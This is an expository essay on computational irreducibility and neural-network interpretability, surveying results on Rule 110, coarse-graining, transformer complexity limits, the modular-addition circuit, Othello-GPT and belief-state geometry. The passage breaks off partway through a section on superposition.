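P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC is the class of problems that can be solved very fast in parallel, meaning that with polynomially many processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would give one for every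 problem in P, and P would equal NC. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NC differ. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) explains that, on that assumption, nobody can predict Rule 110 that fast, even with polynomially many processors.

The theorem makes it very unlikely that any method could always replace a run of t steps with about (log₂ t)² parallel rounds, which is about 400 rounds for a million steps. It does not exclude a method that takes √t rounds, which would be 1,000 for the same run. The theorem also concerns the hardest starting rows, so many rows could still be easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which never changes.

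*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further, arguing that because Rule 110 is universal, computing a cell requires simulating every step in sequence. Neither universality nor P-completeness implies this. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs, for any k, an automaton that is P-complete to predict but takes nᵏ steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. With k = 3, the automaton takes a million steps to imitate 100. For rows that encode the machine, an observer who knew this could run the machine directly and avoid nearly all the work.

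Irreducibility is hard to define because small speedups are always available. For any elementary automaton, one can tabulate what every block of 30 cells does to its middle ten over ten steps, in about a billion entries, and then use the table to advance the automaton ten steps at a time. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a process irreducible, roughly, if nobody can compute its nth state without also computing the states before it. They allow for approximations to those states, and prove that no computation of such a process can be faster than an efficient simulation. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that nobody has rigorously shown that Rule 110 meets this definition. Rule 110 is the best-understood candidate for irreducibility, but it has been proved hard to speed up only in one specific way, under an assumption, and for its worst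 starting rows.

### Prediction at a larger scale

A person who cannot predict every cell may still be able to predict something worth knowing. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how often this is true of the 256 elementary automata. The method of Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, has three steps:

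1. Group the cells into blocks of N, and work out what each block will contain after N steps, given its present contents and those of its two neighbours.
2. Choose a projection P, which replaces each block with a single symbol. This is where information is lost.
3. Check whether the symbols follow a rule of their own.

If f is the original rule applied N times to three neighbouring blocks, the last step requires a new rule g such that, for all possible blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃,

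P(f(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

Simulating the details and then summarising them must give exactly the same result as summarising them first and then running the simpler rule on the summary.

Rule 146 is an example. It produces a 1 only from the patterns 001, 100 and 111, and its output looks random. With blocks of three, let P turn 111 into 1 and everything else into 0. The symbols then follow rule 128, under which blocks of 1s shrink. The symbols follow this rule because three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row on the previous step, as one can check by trying the alternatives. A solid block of at least three 1s must therefore have come from a wider one, whatever the disorder around it, and wide blocks shrink at a known rate.

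Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The quality of the resulting predictions varied a great deal.

| Rule | Coarse version | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 184, a model of one-lane traffic | Three states, from blocks of 2 | Where the road is empty, flowing or jammed |
| 146 | Rule 128, from blocks of 3 | How solid blocks of 1s shrink |
| 110 | Rule 0, from blocks of 5 | Only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row |
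| 30 | None found | – |

The traffic result for Rule 184 is the kind of description people want, because its variables mean something to a driver, but Rule 184 was never a candidate for irreducibility. The result for Rule 146 is less useful than it looks. In a random starting row, only one block in eight is 111, and a block is still 111 after three steps only if both its neighbours were 111 too. That leaves one block in 512 after three steps, so the coarse description soon predicts little except zeros. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe the prediction for Rule 110 as trivial. They found other coarse-grainings of Rule 110, one of which merges away 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells, but these discard only details that make no difference later, so what remains is as complex as before.

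Israeli and Goldenfeld's claim that some of these systems are irreducible also depends on how they define irreducibility. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they treat it as equivalent to undecidability, which means that no algorithm can answer every question about the system's unlimited future, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. Rule 110 is undecidable because it is universal, but undecidability does not determine how quickly someone can predict a fixed number of steps.

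The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images or colour reversals. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked the computing power to search larger blocks, and argued that nearly all automata become simple at a large enough scale. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for every way of reducing one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions, but none for the 16 rules, and it is still not known whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all.

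*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) takes this reasoning further and argues that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables. Its example is air, whose molecules move chaotically even though its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. The gas law shows that unpredictable details can coexist with a simple larger-scale theory, but not that every system has such a theory. Nobody has found one for Rule 30 since Wolfram began studying it in the early 1980s, and a law about averages wouldn't help someone who needs to know the value of a particular cell.

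### Wolfram's account of machine learning

In August 2024 Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, applied irreducibility to neural networks. He argued that training searches through the enormous variety of things simple programs do and keeps whatever happens to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. The process is like making a wall by fitting together stones found lying around. Because most of what training finds is irreducible, he argued, people can trace the steps but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of why they work.

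Wolfram's evidence comes from very small models. In a "rule array", every position at every time step uses one of two simple rules, for example rule 4 or rule 146, and the pattern of choices corresponds to a network's weights. The training procedure flips one randomly chosen rule at a time and keeps the flip unless it makes the result worse. Wolfram used this to find arrays in which a pattern survives for exactly 50 steps. With 50,000 such mutations, he also trained an array to approximate a mathematical function with sudden jumps. Repeated searches gave different solutions, most of which looked intricate when plotted and had no mechanism that he could identify.

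These experiments show that a crude search can solve such tasks and that its solutions tend to look messy. They are much weaker evidence that the solutions are irreducible. Rule 90 also looks random from a random start, yet it has a one-line shortcut. Wolfram did not prove a lower bound for any of his trained arrays, and he describes their processes as ones that "we can expect to be" irreducible. Irreducibility is also a claim about how the computation needed for prediction grows with the length of a run, but each array has a fixed size. Some of his arrays compute functions of three yes-or-no inputs, so a table with eight rows gives all the outputs of such an array, however complicated its interior.

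Some of his own results suggest that the messiness comes partly from the search. For the 50-step task, he built a simple solution by hand by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right position, which random mutation normally missed. On a similar task, a search that started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful change found a slow but plainly mechanical solution. He also built readable arrays for the functions behind rules 30 and 110, but they were considerably larger than those found by mutation. This size difference fits a trade-off between compactness and readability at least as well as it fits the claim that understandable systems cannot perform these tasks.

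Wolfram holds that every irreducible system still contains "pockets" of reducibility, and that science consists largely of finding them. For machine learning, he mentions the smooth progress curves of large training runs. He questions whether such pockets will concern anything people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld give an artificial example of how they might not, using an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The digits are perfectly predictable but provide no information about the letters.

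In another experiment, described in *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a 59-layer network with 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to see whether it could find such pockets. The network continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly, but the complicated parts only roughly. This result is consistent with the complicated parts being irreducible, but also with the network having missed a shortcut.

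Wolfram's argument gives no estimate of how large the pockets are in real networks, so their size has to be found by observation. Researchers have since identified specific mechanisms inside large language models, and physicists have found larger-scale theories of some kinds of training. Neither result would be surprising if the pockets are large.

### How much a language model can compute in sequence

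Irreducibility matters most for long sequential computations, and a language model performs few steps in sequence to produce a single token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. Most of the arithmetic within a layer can be done in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that one pass through a transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 contains the functions that circuits of "threshold gates" can compute when their depth stays fixed as the input grows. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. TC0 lies inside NC, the class of problems with very fast parallel solutions. So if P and NC differ, no single transformer can predict Rule 110 in one pass for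 every starting row and number of steps. A transformer could still predict a fixed number of steps by using a few layers for each step.

The limit rules out a long irreducible computation within one pass, but it does not make the pass easy to understand or predict. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed in *Number-theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-random Functions* (1997) that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute functions whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has only feasible computing power. Like the pseudorandom generators of the previous section, such a circuit would be unpredictable to outsiders without a long chain of steps. The limit also does not establish whether someone could predict a particular network's output with less arithmetic than the network uses.

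A transformer can do more sequential computation by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. A model that writes 10,000 tokens passes through its layers 10,000 times in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that transformers which can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. A suitable transformer could therefore write out Rule 110 row by row. In Finzi and colleagues' experiment, networks that wrote out Rule 54 in stages benefited from the same kind of extra sequential computation.

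If P and NC differ, no very fast parallel method can predict the final answers of every model that reasons at length. In particular, no transformer could do it reliably in one pass. This limits our ability to forecast a model's conclusions without letting it reason, but the limit applies to the hardest cases among all possible weights. If a trained model writes 500 tokens before naming the capital of France, anyone can still predict, without reading them, that it will almost certainly answer "Paris".

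### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Complexity theorists have also studied explanation directly, by turning "why did the model decide this?" into questions with exact answers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard three such questions are for three kinds of model. Suppose a model rejects a loan application described by yes-or-no features. The first question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. The second is what smallest set of features guarantees the rejection, whatever the others are. The third is how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to approval when some are fixed.

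| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees it | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of completions that lead to approval | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. If P and NP differ, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. #P-complete counting problems are at least as hard. For a network with several layers, even checking that a given set of features guarantees a rejection is difficult, because it means showing that no combination of values for the other features would change the result. Fifty other yes-or-no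 features have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

The multilayer network is the hardest or tied for the hardest in every row, which agrees with the common view that such networks are less interpretable. Decision trees are the usual example of a model that people can follow, yet one of the three questions is intractable for them, and a different one is intractable even for a single linear unit. Because hardness depends on the question as well as the model, it cannot serve as a general measure of how opaque a model is.

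Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually by studying their parts. Researchers look for a "circuit", a small subset of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of this search in networks with several fully connected layers. Many are intractable, including ones that require finding the smallest circuit. Several remain intractable even when features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

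They also proved that some more modest questions are tractable. For example, a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the behaviour on a given input breaks, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. It may be far from the smallest possible circuit, but it would be enough for many purposes.

In *What Makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?* (2025), Shahaf Bassan and colleagues studied ensembles, which combine the votes of simpler models. Explanations can be computed efficiently for an ensemble of a small number of decision trees, but not for an ensemble of even a small, fixed number of linear models. Many of these kinds of explanation are easy to compute for a single linear model, so the difficulty comes from combining the models.

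All of these are worst-case results. They show that no algorithm works quickly for every possible network, including networks designed to encode a hard puzzle. Training produces a tiny and unusual fraction of possible networks, and the theorems don't establish whether that fraction includes the hard cases.

Song and Grochow's search for coarse-grainings shows that a problem can be far easier in practice than in the worst case. Blocks of seven cells have 2¹²⁸ possible projections, and checking all of them at one per millisecond would take about 10²⁸ years. Their program abandoned unpromising branches early and finished on an ordinary laptop. The difficulty of a single case also depended heavily on where the search began. To reduce rule 29 to rule 51, one version of the program needed 1.35 million comparisons and another needed 241,000, but a search that happened to begin with a different block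 needed only 60.

A particular trained network could be easier to explain than the worst case, or just as hard. Proving that it is just as hard would require a theorem about the networks that training produces. Without such a theorem, researchers can only try to explain the network and see how far they get.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The hardness results leave open whether a network's striking properties always have reasons, even if those reasons are hard to find. In mathematics, striking properties usually seem to have reasons. For example, number theorists can explain why e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, though it looks like a fluke. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that, in general, when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

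Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on formal explanations of neural networks, proposed a precise version in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has the relevant property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

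A circuit that behaved like a random shuffle of the strings would almost certainly lack this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number that do is 2ⁿ. With n = 10, that is 1,024 out of roughly a million inputs, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If the only gate in a circuit flips the last bit, an input that ends in 0 always gives an output that ends in 1.

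Neyman conjectures that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, which is a string of polynomial length, and accepts or rejects the explanation. The program would accept at least one explanation for every circuit with the property, but no explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits.

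The explanation need not be a proof, because the program may occasionally accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property. Requiring a proof would probably be too strong, since most complexity theorists think that some true statements of this form have no short proof. Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation could be infeasible to find, or quick for a computer to check but too long for a person to read. A trained neural network is not a reversible circuit of bits, so applying the idea to language models would take further work.

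Neyman proposed the conjecture without a proof. Refuting it would be at least as hard as proving that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem. If every circuit with the property had a short proof of it, the checking program could verify that proof, and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore show that some of these circuits have no short proof, which would imply that P and NP are different.

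## Experiments on systems whose workings are known

When researchers cannot explain a system, the system may have no short explanation, or their method may be poor. They can distinguish these possibilities by applying the method to a system with a known mechanism. If the method misses that mechanism, the opacity comes from the method and is not evidence that the system is complex.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

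In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded every transistor. They treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

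Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for instance) and fetches the next. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least part of this hierarchy.

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more than the total.) The transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which any program can use. Presumably one game's start-up code needed an operation that the others did not. A neuroscientist who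 found cells like the last 186 might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

The other analyses misled in similar ways:

- **Tuning.** Neuroscientists often plot how a cell's firing rate varies with a stimulus. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but the five they present have no direct role in setting the brightness.
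- **Wiring.** An algorithm that groups transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.
- **Influence between regions.** Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.
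- **Rhythms.** The average activity of each region oscillated, and its strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. In brains, researchers often read this pattern as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system brings itself to the border between order and disorder.

The last result is directly relevant to complexity, because a supposed signature of self-organisation appeared in a chip that a small team designed by hand.

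#### Is a processor too unlike a brain?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a processor and a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Methods that suit one may not suit the other, because brains vary in their response to the same situation, have spare circuits that compensate for damage, and rewire themselves as they learn. In a brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", whereas a processor's software is separate from its hardware.

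Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from a brain, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It is deterministic, has far fewer parts, and allows any experiment a researcher could want. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. Their argument is persuasive about randomness and spare circuits, which can only make lesions harder to interpret, but less so about specialisation. If brain regions do have separate jobs, damage to one may be more informative than damage to a transistor, though Jonas and Kording suspect that this division is partly an illusion.

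Their own experiment was also limited because the chip was doing many things at once. They concede that lesions would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation. They add that anyone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against neuroscience as a whole.

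Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that a better method can identify important parts of a network that single lesions miss. They evolved a very small neural network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, yet removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of parts and averaged each part's contribution. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. The network was the same in both analyses, so its apparent lack of order in the first was due to the method.

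A ranking of parts does not describe a mechanism, and researchers disagree about what would count as one. In response to the microprocessor study, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) calls for a formal definition of success, so that claims to understand a circuit can be proved wrong.

### Short algorithms inside unreadable networks

For neural networks, the nearest equivalent of the chip is a network that researchers build from a known program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes compilers that translate a simple program directly into weights. These weights look unlike those that training produces, so some researchers retrain the network while forcing it to keep the program's structure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents a test set of 84 such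 networks, in which the true roles of 163 components are known. Researchers can check an explanation against these known roles instead of judging whether it sounds plausible.

#### Addition on a circle

In the best-known early example, researchers had less information to start with, since they knew the task exactly but not how the network did it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and much later became almost perfectly accurate on the rest. It had more than 200,000 weights, and a list of them does not reveal how it did the addition.

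Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It converts each input into a point on a circle, so that a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It multiplies these values to add the two angles:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

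3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is the correct sum:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

A 12-hour clock shows why the last step helps. With k = 1 each hour is 30°, so the inputs 9 and 5 lie at 270° and 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score almost as much. With k = 5 each hour is 150°, and the neighbours score badly.

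| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On a clock with 113 hours, the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its immediate neighbours if the network used k = 1 alone. The network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

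Several tests support this account. A sum of scores of this form, at the five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing them all with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Nanda and colleagues also identified ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the network's loss, and removing them made it do worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

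A network can therefore be unreadable weight by weight and still carry out an algorithm that can be described in four steps. Wolfram argued that training mostly yields mechanisms with no such summary, but this network's mechanism has one. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is too large. The network uses a different algorithm, so searching its weights for the human procedure would have failed.

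Later researchers confirmed the circles but found more than one algorithm. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues named the original algorithm the "clock" and found that some networks use another, the "pizza", or run several algorithms in parallel. The pizza method adds the two points on the circle as vectors, and their sum lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) showed that the two methods are closely related, because the pizza's discs are flattened projections of the torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) that other networks use. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from modular addition to other mathematical groups, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust pattern across studies. *Clustering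 and Alignment* (2024) calls an equally detailed account of the training process an open problem.

#### Othello: a board or a bag of rules

Othello-GPT is a harder case. It is a transformer with 25 million weights that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's pieces on an 8 × 8 board. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but more than 99 per cent of the moves the network predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

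Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. The probes succeeded, and when researchers altered the activations along the directions the probes had identified, the predicted moves changed. The usual interpretation is that the network first updates an internal board and then computes the legal moves from it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

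In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) regard the board as a possible example of genuine emergence, since it would be a compact description that still predicts what the network does. But they note that another analysis concluded the supposed board model is really a large "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that are each reliable only in certain positions, such as one that infers a square's colour from a recent move and two neighbouring squares. They also consider the evidence that the board causes the predictions to be weak.

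The experiments that altered the activations show that the board information has some effect, but not that it accounts for most of the network's success. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes the middle position that a model of the board exists but explains only part of the behaviour, alongside brittle heuristics. The two descriptions are compatible, because the state of the 64 squares may be a compact summary of the game so far even if the network needs thousands of narrow rules to compute and use it. Researchers would then be able to describe briefly what the network represents, but not how it works.

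Whether a network learns to track the board also depends on the games it is trained on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared a network trained on synthetic games with one trained on championship games. When the researchers forced the networks to depart from their usual play, the one trained on synthetic games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players reach only a narrow range of positions, which may be why the second network never learned to track the board reliably.

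### Training data of known complexity

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the system or its task. In other experiments, they controlled the process that generated the training data so that they knew how much structure there was to learn.

#### The geometry of prediction

A hidden Markov model generates symbols while moving at random between states that an observer cannot see. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a coin toss between 0 and 1. An observer who knows the pattern but not the current position initially assigns each position a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first symbol is 0. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a coin toss that came up 0, so the observer expects the fixed 1 next with probability ⅔ and the fixed 0 with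 probability ⅓. If the second symbol is also 0, it must be the fixed 0, so the next symbol must be 1.

In general, if η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for emitting symbol x and moving from one state to another, then seeing x changes the list to

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, each list is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a pattern, the belief-state geometry. In the long run these points correspond to the causal states that define statistical complexity.

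The example also shows that symbols can be equally unpredictable for different reasons. Before seeing anything, the observer gives the next symbol even odds because she does not know the position. After seeing 0 and then 1, she knows the position exactly, but the odds are again even because the next symbol is the coin toss. Her next-symbol predictions alone would therefore not show whether she knows the position.

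Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers distinguish such states. They first used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols, whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the ideal observer's probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which became clearer during training. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

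Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched differences in next-symbol odds (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that it would need only later. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

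The theory predicted the internal pattern before anyone looked for it, which makes this stronger evidence than a pattern explained only after it was found. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs using anything like the formula. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this question by describing attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between tokens, as moving information within the space of beliefs.

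*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers represent a process with several parts as separate factors, which could require far fewer dimensions. Ten independent parts with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but representing each part as a separate triangle takes only 20 dimensions in total. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the Mess3 experiment to study how the mechanism changes with network size.

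The same idea may explain why Othello-GPT represents the board. Shai and colleagues point out that in a game without hidden information, the board position determines the probabilities of all future moves, so an ideal predictor's belief state is the board position.

#### Learning from cellular automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, varied the complexity of the training data and measured how useful the resulting networks were. They trained separate copies of a modified GPT-2, an older language model, each on the output of one elementary cellular automaton. They then froze the networks' internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks: an easy and a hard puzzle about changing shapes, and predicting chess moves.

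The rules fall into Wolfram's four classes: uniform, periodic, chaotic and complex, the last of which mixes order and disorder. On the puzzles, networks trained on chaotic or complex rules learned faster on average than those trained on uniform or periodic ones. Networks trained on complex rules did best at chess. Networks trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on chess and the hard puzzle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, and conjecture that exposure to complexity may be all that intelligence requires.

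The evidence for the sweet spot is weaker than the evidence that networks learn little from very simple rules. The main measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, counts the distinct substrings in the data, so it rises with disorder and is highest for noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chaotic rules may be too random to predict, but every rule determines the next row completely. Rule 150 adds three neighbouring cells without carrying, and rule 105 swaps 0 and 1 in the result, so both have shortcuts like that of rule 90. Rule 146 can be coarse-grained, as Israeli and Goldenfeld found. These rules look random but have considerable structure, which the networks may have failed to find or reuse.

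Zhang and colleagues also examined the networks' attention weights. The current row is enough to predict the next, but networks trained on more complex data gave more weight to the last ten rows (a correlation of 0.66). They had apparently learned a more complicated solution than necessary from a simple rule with complex output. However, attention weights show where a network draws information from, not how much that information affects the result.

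Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether the idea is useful in practice on larger models. Their automata run on a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and a small random neural network supplies a new rule for each sequence. A model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. The team trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights first on 164 million tokens of this data, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

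This preliminary training typically reduced the final prediction error (perplexity) by 4 to 6 per cent, and the models needed less data to reach a given perplexity. It worked better than preliminary training on 1.6 billion tokens of natural language. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

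Lee and colleagues found that the best level of complexity depended on what the model was for. Models for code gained most from simpler automata, and models for mathematics and web text from more complex ones. They measured complexity by how far a standard file compressor could shrink the data, which again mixes structure with disorder. Both studies show that the complexity of training data affects what a network learns, but neither measured whether networks trained on complex data were more complex or harder to understand.

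### From small systems to large ones

A single small example is enough to refute a general claim. The addition network follows a short algorithm even though its weights are unreadable, so unreadable weights do not rule out a short algorithm. Standard methods failed on complete data from the microprocessor, whose mechanism is understandable, so their failure on another system does not prove that it lacks such a mechanism. These examples do not show how often large networks resemble either system.

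Small examples are poor evidence of that frequency, because researchers choose tidy ones. Modular addition can be done by rotating around a circle, and the state of an Othello game can be summarized by its board. Nobody knows of a comparably short procedure for continuing arbitrary English text. A large model might contain thousands of mechanisms as neat as the addition circuit and still be opaque as a whole, because no person could keep track of how they combine.

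The methods also do not automatically work on large language models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze a one-layer model trained on one task. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, they expect the full belief state to need more dimensions than a model has, so the model would have to compress it in some unknown way. Researchers also could not calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the model's activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore proposes a way to search large models for these geometric patterns without knowing the hidden states, and a test for patterns that only look like beliefs.

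## What examination of large language models has found

Nanda and colleagues could explain their addition network partly because it did only one thing. A large language model does an enormous number of things, and many of its neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons mean either that the network is cluttered or that single neurons are the wrong units for describing it.

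### Superposition

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network that has to represent more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Instead, it represents each feature as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and has to represent three concepts. Training could place the three directions 120° apart:

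| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Paris | −0.5 | −0.87 |

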